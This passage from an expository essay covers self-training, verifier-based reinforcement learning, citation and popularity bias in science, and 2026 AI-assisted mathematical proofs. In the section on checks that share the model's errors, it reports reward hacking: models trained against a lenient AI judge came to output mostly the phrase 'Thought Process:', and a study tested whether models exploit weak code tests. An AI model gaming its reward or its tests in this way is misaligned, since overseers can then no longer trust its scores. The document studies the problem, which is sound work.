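He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the verdict is still the model's own opinion, so it isn't a verifier in the sense used here. The method works because the model is judging an easier question. It would not help a model with a false belief about how Python rounds, because the model would probably apply the same belief when checking.

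A few independent checks may be enough to stabilise training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers rewarded the majority answer only if it also passed a formal proof check. The resulting model averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 for a model trained on gold labels. In another study, supplying the correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

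### Filtering generated text

Developers also use verifiers to select generated text for ordinary training by imitation. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how good the filter must be when each question has two possible answers. Let $p$ be the share of generated answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the filter keeps a correct answer, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the new model learns the correct answers if

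$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and learns the wrong ones if $p$ is above this limit. The condition amounts to saying that more than half of the answers that remain must be correct. Without a filter the limit is 50%. A filter that keeps every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones raises it to 80%.

This is stricter than requiring a positive $J$, but it covers only one round of filtering. If a filter keeps half of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, and each new model reproduces the frequencies of the remaining answers, B's odds double every round and its share rises from 30% to 46%, then 63%, then 77%.

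Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a small model that computes the eigenvalues of matrices. The model's first choice was accurate to within 1% for 20% of the matrices. Its 50 most probable candidates included an accurate answer for 60%, but the most probable of the 50 was accurate for only 19%, so the model's own probabilities did not identify the accurate answers it could produce.

They then trained new models on up to ten million generated answers. Without a filter, the new model was worse than the original, while a perfect filter nearly doubled its accuracy. If a filter kept every accurate answer, it could also let through about half of the inaccurate ones and the new model would still match the original.

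A second experiment compared several ways of choosing which of Llama-2's news summaries to train on. Llama-3 was better at summarising, but selection by Llama-3 was no better than random selection, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. Selection by Llama-2's own probabilities yielded more useful summaries, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from.

The long-run result depends even more on the verifier. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse repeated retraining in which a verifier accepts only data close to its standard for plausibility. They prove, for a simple statistical model, that the estimate eventually moves to the centre of the verifier's accepted range. Making the verifier stricter changes only how quickly this happens.

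Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, a model starts with an estimate of 7, and the verifier's range is centred on 11. Retraining moves the estimate towards 11, so it improves until it reaches 10 and then gets worse. The verifier acts much like the learner's prior in iterated learning. Even with a biased verifier, retraining can still be worthwhile when the starting model is poor. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, and after 40 rounds of filtered retraining its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000.

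### Publishing by a standard

Riis studies what happens to a whole body of public text in such a loop. In the second theorem mentioned earlier, simple models look a few words ahead as they write, and the next models learn from the text they publish. If the models publish whatever they generate, the text settles into a state where a model with a short memory can predict it as well as one with a long memory. For example, the original text might always close a bracket four words after opening it. A model that uses only the last two words as context can't follow that rule, so the pattern disappears.

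If publication instead depends on a standard of quality, correctness or novelty that a short memory can't meet, longer patterns can survive indefinitely. Riis compared the two cases in a small experiment with an alphabet of five symbols, starting from the same text. The models looked two symbols back and two ahead. Riis measured how far the published five-symbol sequences differed from what short memory alone would produce. Over 40 rounds, this difference fell almost to zero when the models published everything they generated. When a standard decided what was published, it levelled off at 2.57 bits, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64.

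The theorem assumes a standard that requires longer patterns, so it shows that selection can preserve structure, but not that the structure will be true. A publisher who rewarded an elaborate falsehood could sustain that too. Riis also points out that publishing only finished successes keeps later learners from seeing the failed attempts that could teach them how to debug a program or search for a proof.

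### Favouring the more familiar of two correct proofs

A perfect verifier removes the advantage of popular wrong answers, but some correct answers are still more popular than others. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested what happens to more and less popular correct answers in formal mathematics, where the program Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did better than the original when both had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when they had hundreds.

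To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how probable each had been before training. Training often raised the probability of the most probable proofs but hardly ever that of the least probable ones, even though all of them had earned the same reward.

The idealised formula does not predict this, since it multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, but Rad and colleagues' model does. In their model, each solution has its own score, which training raises whenever the solution is sampled and rewarded. A correct proof that the language model writes twice as often as another gets twice as many increases, so its lead grows until it displaces the other correct proofs. He, Fried and Welleck are less certain of the cause and suspect the optimisation algorithm.

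To fix this, they reduced the reward for more probable correct proofs. With 32 attempts, the reward for a correct proof ranged from 0.75 for the most probable attempt to 0.99 for the least probable, while a wrong proof still received 0. They also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the original model and made a second pass over each batch. The model trained this way solved 8,065 of the training theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the original model. Strengthening only the penalty stopped the decline with many attempts but brought little improvement.

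Losing a rare proof can do harm even when a common one establishes the same theorem, because the rare proof may use the only technique that can prove some harder theorem. Once a model has stopped producing the rare proof, its output can't show that the technique is needed.

### Does verified training teach anything new?

These results belong to a larger dispute over whether reinforcement learning with a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that original models often match or overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the benefit of training to a few decisions that the original model would not have made, but says the larger question is still debated. Rad and colleagues take the sceptical side, because in their model an answer that starts with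 zero probability can never appear.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, but argues that a suitable curriculum (a planned order of training problems) can overcome this limit. It counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that the original model could not, given the same large number of attempts.

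The zero-share argument doesn't rule this out, because it treats each question separately. Practice on easier problems can lead the model to occasionally answer a harder one correctly, and the verifier can then reward that answer.

The two sides also disagree partly because it is hard to establish that a model would never produce a given solution. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from 256 samples about 97% of the time. If training made it common, researchers could disagree about whether that was a new ability or sharpening. Lucky guesses can also make the original model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so with hundreds of attempts a model may hit the right one through faulty reasoning.

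Lucky guesses rarely pass as formal proofs, so the Lean results are some of the clearest evidence that ordinary GRPO can narrow what a model finds. They also suggest that the narrowing is avoidable. After a larger training run with the new method, the model proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model. It is unknown whether the original model would have found the remaining proofs with thousands of attempts. Either way, making a one-in-10,000 solution common is useful, and majority voting can't do that.

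### Checks that share the model's errors

Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. In the running example, suppose a weak test rejects C but always passes A and B. In the idealised calculation, C disappears, but popularity still determines the shares of A and B. They keep their ratio of five to three, so B levels off at 37.5%.

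Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this kind of error on simple Python exercises. The original exercises have about three tests each, while an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained copies of the same small model with one set of tests or the other. The original tests passed many programs that the extended ones rejected, and 48% of these programs turned out to be really wrong. (Many of the other rejections came from flaws in the extended tests.)

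The weak tests did little damage. They inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new exercises the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. So training apparently preserved existing errors instead of teaching the model to exploit the tests. Zhang used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might lead to more exploitation.

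Learned verifiers are easier to exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model acting as judge tended to approve any answer that began like a piece of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, which used a reward model (a network trained to score the steps of a solution), accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%. Even a formal proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

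Adding judges helps less when their votes aren't independent. Nine independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Two independent judges with 80% accuracy, with ties broken at random, are right 80% of the time, the same as one judge.

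A judge from the same family as the model it checks may have learned the same misconceptions. If both have learned, incorrectly, that Python rounds halves away from zero, the judge will approve 3 as the value of `round(2.5)` and reject the correct answer, 2. Even if the judge is right 95% of the time overall, $J$ is negative on those questions, and training would make the correct answer rarer.

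## Popularity and truth in the scientific literature

Few scientific claims can be checked as easily as code, which a Python interpreter can run. A model learns psychology or medicine mostly from what researchers have published and how often others repeat it. If scientists repeat sound findings more often than unsound ones, a model that favours common claims benefits from their judgment.

### Do sound findings get more citations?

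Researchers test a published finding by replicating it, which means asking the same question again with independent data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes the largest recent effort, in which teams tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 journals. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. These results don't establish how many of the findings are false, because thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, and a replication can itself go wrong.

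In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared the citations of 80 papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The press release misreported this as "153 times more", as a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper points out.

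The post also objects to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable by whether one new study reached statistical significance. A reader adds in a comment that if replicators pick studies that are both famous and doubtful, famous studies will fail to replicate more often in their sample, even if that isn't true of science as a whole. This is less of a concern here because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose these three projects for their objective selection criteria.

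Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. Experts had bet beforehand on which findings would replicate, and the papers they expected to fail also had more citations, so reviewers could perhaps have predicted the failures too. But this ability may be limited. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which draws on a broader sample of claims, human and machine predictions had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replicability. Lax reviewing also isn't needed to explain the pattern, because surprising results are more likely to be flukes and attract more attention.

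Other studies don't find this pattern. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, examined 190 replication attempts, 42% of which succeeded. More-cited findings were slightly more likely to replicate, but the data favoured no relationship by 13 to 1. Two analyses of the psychology replications, by Yang and colleagues and by Schafmeister, found no difference in citations between studies that replicated and those that didn't.

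Together, these studies suggest that citation counts are of very little use in predicting whether a finding in the social and behavioural sciences will replicate. They do not show that popular findings are usually false. Most of the papers they compare appeared in well-known journals, so the studies can't show whether a famous paper is more reliable than an obscure one. The results could be different in physics or chemistry.

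### What happens after a finding fails

Citations might still track the truth in the long run if scientists stopped citing findings that failed to replicate. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, tested this in economics. They started with 204 replicated studies and matched as many as they could with other papers that had gained citations at nearly the same yearly rate before the replication appeared. Studies refuted by replications did not lose citations afterwards. By contrast, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) estimates from 228 papers that citations fell by an average of 14% after a failed replication, and that the decline grew over time.

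Retraction has a much larger effect on citations. Coupé and Reed cite two studies in which retracted biomedical papers lost 65% and 69% of their yearly citations. But journals retract papers only for serious errors or misconduct, so most unreliable findings are never retracted.

A language model is probably influenced more by what later papers say about a finding than by how many there are. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of a large sample of papers that cited the failed findings after the replications came out acknowledged the failure. Some authors do have reasons for disagreeing with a replication. Hardwicke et al. found in 2021 that among articles that cited a contradictory replication but still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original.

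The imbalance extends to Wikipedia. *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs* (2026), a pilot study, searched English Wikipedia for 1,797 studies from a database of replications. Wikipedia cites 177 studies that have a failed replication, and 84% of them appear without any replication cited in the same article. Editors may have added many of these citations before the replication existed, and some are there for historical reasons. Even so, the article gives a model trained on it the original finding but not the failed replication.

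Claims also change as authors pass them on. A 1980 letter reported on opioid use among hospital inpatients, and later papers cited it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) compared 13 million pairs of sentences, one from a citing paper and one from the paper it cited. Later authors tended to describe the original less accurately when an intermediate paper had described it inaccurately. This may be because authors partly copy one another's descriptions instead of returning to the source.

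### How publication bias creates accepted facts

Selection begins before anyone cites a paper, because negative results are harder to publish. In the sample for the large replication study, about 90% of 3,066 claims from 200 papers were statistically significant. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this selection affects a community's beliefs. In the model, each published result raises or lowers the community's confidence in a claim, until the community accepts the claim as fact or drops it.

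Suppose that experiments wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 20% of the time. Readers who take published results at face value should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16 after each positive result (0.80/0.05) and divide them by 4.75 after each negative one (0.95/0.20).

Suppose 1,000 teams test a false claim, and 50 get a positive result while 950 get a negative one. If journals publish all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 50 papers for the claim and 95 against. Belief in the claim can easily rise even though most of the papers are against it, because each paper in favour carries more weight. The table gives the chance that readers who start out 50% sure of the false claim become 99% sure it is true before they become 99% sure it is false.

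| Share of negative results published | Chance that the false claim becomes a fact |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 42% |

A true claim would pass at least 99% of the time in every row. Nissen and colleagues find the same pattern in their own model, where true claims almost always become accepted facts but many false ones do too. Practices such as trying many analyses and reporting the one that works lead to more false claims being accepted. As a partial remedy, Nissen and colleagues suggest making negative results easier to publish as a claim gets close to acceptance.

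This outcome depends on readers not allowing for the unpublished negative results. A reader who knew that only a tenth of negative results appear would multiply the odds by less than 3 for a positive paper and divide them by about 27 for a negative one. The same 145 papers would quickly lead that reader to reject the claim. So the published record can contain enough evidence to reject a false claim even when most readers accept it, and a language model that only imitates those readers will reproduce their mistake.

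### The papers that models suggest

Researchers increasingly ask language models what to read. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested what models suggest without a search tool. They removed the reference details from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the original references. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. Results were similar with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

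Many of the same researchers then repeated the test across the sciences and humanities. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in all. The researchers could match just over 40% of the suggestions to existing works. About 90% of those works were among the most cited 10% of their field and year. Over 60% were among the most cited 1%, more than twice the share in the real reference lists.

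The suggestions also had shorter titles and fewer authors than the real references, and fewer of them were the citing authors' own papers, which may be an improvement. They were about as relevant to the topic as the real references, and the suggestions that existed had the same median publication year.

Language models suggest famous papers more often than people cite them, whereas a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would suggest them about as often. One likely reason is that models recall rare facts less reliably. In the machine-learning study, when GPT-4 invented a reference, the paper the human authors had cited at that point tended to be less well known. Trying to recall an obscure paper apparently often produces a title that doesn't exist, and discarding those titles leaves mostly famous papers. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the larger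 study the gap persisted when the researchers compared the suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited real references.

Suppose 28% of a field's references go to its most cited 1% of papers. If a model that picks such papers 60% of the time starts to supply a quarter of all references, those papers' share rises to 36%. These models are now old, though, and a current model that searches a database may behave differently. Algaba and colleagues expected search to have effects more like those of existing academic search engines.

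Citation bias is different from factual error, because the most famous paper on a subject may be sound. It may also be the paper a newcomer to the field wants. The evidence on replication suggests that preferring famous papers has little effect on accuracy when a model chooses between two original findings. This preference could reduce accuracy when the model chooses between a famous finding and a little-known replication that contradicts it.

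### The scientists that models recognise

Models also recognize famous scientists more often than obscure ones. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for profiles of 100,000 physicists and checked the answers against the physicists' real research areas, affiliations and collaborators. Recognition rose strongly with citation count, and the models' answers agreed most for scientists with more than 10,000 citations.

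Citations did not fully explain which researchers the models recognised. Among physicists with similar records and career stages, the models recognised men more often than women, although Wikipedia's coverage showed no such gap. They also recognised researchers in North America, Western Europe and Oceania more often than those in Asia, Africa and South America.

To test whether a particular source matters, Liu and colleagues looked at 53 physicists who got a Wikipedia page between the training cutoffs of two successive Claude models. Their chance of being recognized rose by 27 percentage points relative to similar physicists, with a 95% interval of 17 to 37. Some of them may have got a page because they had just won a prize or appeared in the news, which would also have put them in other training text, so the page itself may account for only part of the increase.

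Whether a model recognizes a scientist, like how often the scientist is cited, reflects how much attention the scientist has received. A model that doesn't recognize a physicist's name can still state that physicist's results correctly. But when someone asks it for experts on a question, its list will favor people who were already prominent.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

People who rely on such tools could lose touch with less common knowledge even when all the tools' output is true. Peterson models this with 25 people who learn by sampling from a bell-shaped curve with wide tails. The curve represents everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.

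In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, so they leave out more than 40% of the curve. The latest 100 samples form what the public knows. Peterson measures how far this public curve $q$ is from the true curve $p$ with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that don't overlap:

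$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int \left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2 dx}$$

People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth. This gives them a reason to seek out rare knowledge once it becomes scarce, but they learn its value only gradually, from earlier rounds. After nine generations, the results are:

| Price of an AI sample | Distance of public knowledge from the truth |
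|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

The larger discount leaves public knowledge more than four times as far from the truth as no discount. (Peterson's text gives a factor of 3.2, which doesn't fit the distances.)

This result depends largely on the assumptions behind it, including how much the AI leaves out and how fast people notice that rare knowledge has become valuable. Cheap AI does little damage if it covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean. If people notice quickly, they compensate for even a fairly large discount on AI.

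The third assumption matters most for whether knowledge keeps shrinking. Under it, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats the current public curve as all there is to know, which narrows both its own search and the AI's range. Without this assumption, the public loses some of the tails but the loss doesn't grow. Real libraries and archives make the assumption less plausible, because later generations can still go back to the old papers if they think to look.

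All the knowledge in the model is true, whether it lies in the middle of the curve or in the tails. What Peterson calls knowledge collapse is therefore a loss of variety, like the loss of rare words under drift, and not the spread of popular errors. Restricting the AI to the middle of the curve has the same effect as a likelihood filter. The model shows how a price difference could lead a whole society to pass its knowledge through such a filter, but the distances in the table are not forecasts.

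### Are research topics narrowing?

The best-known test on real papers is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and a 22% drop in their engagement with one another's work.

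The narrowing fits Peterson's worry, but its cause appears to be different. Hao and colleagues find that research using AI moves toward subjects with plenty of data, where the tools work best. The papers they studied span several eras of AI, so most of the tools were not chatbots trained on the literature, and the narrowing is weak evidence about self-training. The effect is also fairly small, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from the choices of early adopters.

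### A meaningless phrase

The history of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows more directly how an error can get from papers into models. No such technique exists. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to the digitisation of papers from the 1950s, when software read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. Decades later it turned up in English text by Iranian authors, probably through a separate confusion with scanning electron microscopy, a common technique. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

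Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced it. The researchers judged Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, to be the most likely source, based on what is known about the models' training data. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

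The evidence in this history is weakest for the step from models back into papers. Some of the 22 authors may have made the translation mistake themselves or copied it from a colleague, and a count of papers can't show which authors used a chatbot.

The phrase was also never popular, and "scanning electron microscopy" must be vastly more common in any training set. GPT-3 could still produce the error because the garbled phrase followed those passages in its training data. A model can therefore retain an error that is much rarer than the truth and reproduce it in the right context. Errors of this sort are easy to search for once someone has noticed them, but a plausible false claim in ordinary words would be much harder to trace.

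### Model-written text in new papers

A self-training loop can run through science only if models write a good part of the text that later models learn from. Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated how much models write in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, using words such as "delves" that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers. Liang and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to about 1.1 million papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. By September 2024, their estimates had reached 22% for computer science, compared with at most 9% for mathematics and for the *Nature* family of journals.

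Both sets of figures stop in 2024, and the share is almost certainly higher now. They measure wording but not where the claims came from. An author who has a chatbot polish the report of a new experiment still adds an observation that didn't come from a model, even if the prose becomes more uniform. Introductions and review articles are more exposed because their authors mostly restate what others have found, and a model can supply both the statement and a famous paper to cite for it.

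## Whether models can overturn accepted scientific beliefs

In 2026, AI systems proved several mathematical results that contradicted what specialists expected. This suggests that self-training can do more than strengthen what is already common, since otherwise a model should never be able to correct a whole field. But a program can check a mathematical proof, while most sciences settle disputes more slowly and with less independent checks.

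### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about $n^3$ multiplications. For centuries people thought this was the fastest way, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices takes only about $n^{2.81}$ operations.

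The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, is the lowest power of $n$ that the number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be below 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" in this answer. Aaronson was sceptical because there was no strong argument for it. If $n$ is 10,000, an exponent of 2 means about 100 million operations, 2.25 means a billion and 3 means a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

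By 2024 the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent $\omega$ was about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that methods this fast exist but did not construct one, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit algorithm. OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extended it to methods that use only integer coefficients. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's proof could not give a bound below 9/4, though other ingredients still might.

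On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can beat an exponent of 9/4. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of multiplications must be a few times $n^2$, which doesn't show that the exponent is above 2. As Maier explains, the new proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain computing networks. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and a separate theorem limits how small they can get. Repeated shrinking would make them smaller than that limit allows, so the algorithm can't exist.

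OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, the proof checker described earlier. The formal statement allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, while the written proof also covers division. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields, such as the real numbers, can avoid division without increasing the exponent.

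In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch writes that he had thought 2.25 might be the true exponent for matrix multiplication if nobody improved on it for a while, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He adds that an exponent of 2 is still possible for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

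### Two disproved conjectures

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than a constant times $n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, he expected the number of pairs to stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. Mathematicians generally expected him to be right. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

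The proof uses algebraic number theory, which seems remote from points in a plane. According to Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't*, nine mathematicians verified the proof, and the gain in the exponent is 0.014. Nobody could have noticed such a gain by drawing examples, because an ordinary grid with unit spacing already gives about $2n$ pairs, and $n^{1.014}$ doesn't exceed that until $n$ is around $3\times10^{21}$. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the proof as the first by AI that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had produced it without AI.

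The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn each point into another by means of polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, a map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture held that a polynomial map with this property can always be reversed as a whole. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the model Claude Fable:

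$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows calculus can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

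Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that for a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to find the map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

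In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that they had been divided, which makes this a weaker case of an overturned consensus than the other two. It also denied that anyone had found a counterexample. A model can help find a new result without the result entering its parameters, and it will repeat what its training text contained until someone retrains it or gives it the result in a prompt.

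### An assumption behind other theorems

Some unproved beliefs matter because other results depend on them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis is that any method for solving this problem takes time that grows exponentially with $n$ in the worst case. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains that many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly depend on this hypothesis.

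In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation was available about a month later. Every theorem that assumes the hypothesis has lost its premise, however many papers have cited the theorem. But the hypothesis was a good guide in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

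### How often the results are surprising

These are selected cases, and AI has also confirmed popular beliefs. Most mathematicians thought that the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was true, and in November 2026 Alpöge proved it with internal Claude models. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not the result was expected.

AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls this unprecedented in the history of science. OpenAI's October 6 collection reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 78 of these results (21%) are counterexamples. This figure doesn't measure how often AI overturned an accepted belief, because a counterexample may refute a conjecture few people believed,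 and the matrix multiplication result contradicted a common expectation without being a counterexample.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and more than 90% of them led to no result in the collection. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired fourteen. The withdrawn manuscripts had no formal proof, and their error was a wrong sign. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

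Formal checking can also establish a result before specialists understand it. OpenAI's October collection included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and its central construction completely new. The proof had already passed Lean's checker, so its acceptance did not depend on whether experts found it natural.

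### What the cases say about self-training

The mathematical results show that a model trained on existing text can do more than repeat accepted views. But the companies have published little about how they trained these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from human mathematics in the training text, reinforcement learning with a verifier, training on generated text, or long reasoning on the problem itself. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October results. A real test of self-training would need a second model that differs only in its training loop, and no one has released one.

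Still, the results fit the findings about verifiers from the smaller experiments. A model may produce a valid proof of a surprising theorem only once in 10,000 attempts. A reliable checker can identify that proof, while a majority vote would choose the expected answer.

Mathematics is also unusual because solving a problem requires no new observations. The Jacobian counterexample follows from rules that every mathematician already knew, so a model could in principle find it by reasoning alone. A chemist in 1700 could not have worked out the atomic weight of oxygen without new measurements.

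Silver and Sutton's thought experiment, in which an agent learns only from the ideas of an earlier century, suggests a better test for the natural sciences. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1915, when Einstein completed general relativity. Astronomers already knew by then that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from Newton's prediction, so the text would contain evidence against the accepted theory. Proposing something like Einstein's theory would show that the model could give a neglected anomaly more weight than a popular explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because so little text survives from before 1915 that the model might be too weak. The researchers would also have to exclude later editions and commentaries, which could reveal the answer.

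### Checking claims in other fields

A model can overturn a belief more easily when people can check its claim quickly and without relying on that belief. The times in this table are approximate.

| Kind of claim | What checks it | Time | How a shared error can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that examines every step | Minutes to days | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
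| Informal proof | Specialists who read it | Weeks to years | Readers miss the same gap |
| Simulation | A computer model of the system | Minutes to weeks | The computer model contains the error |
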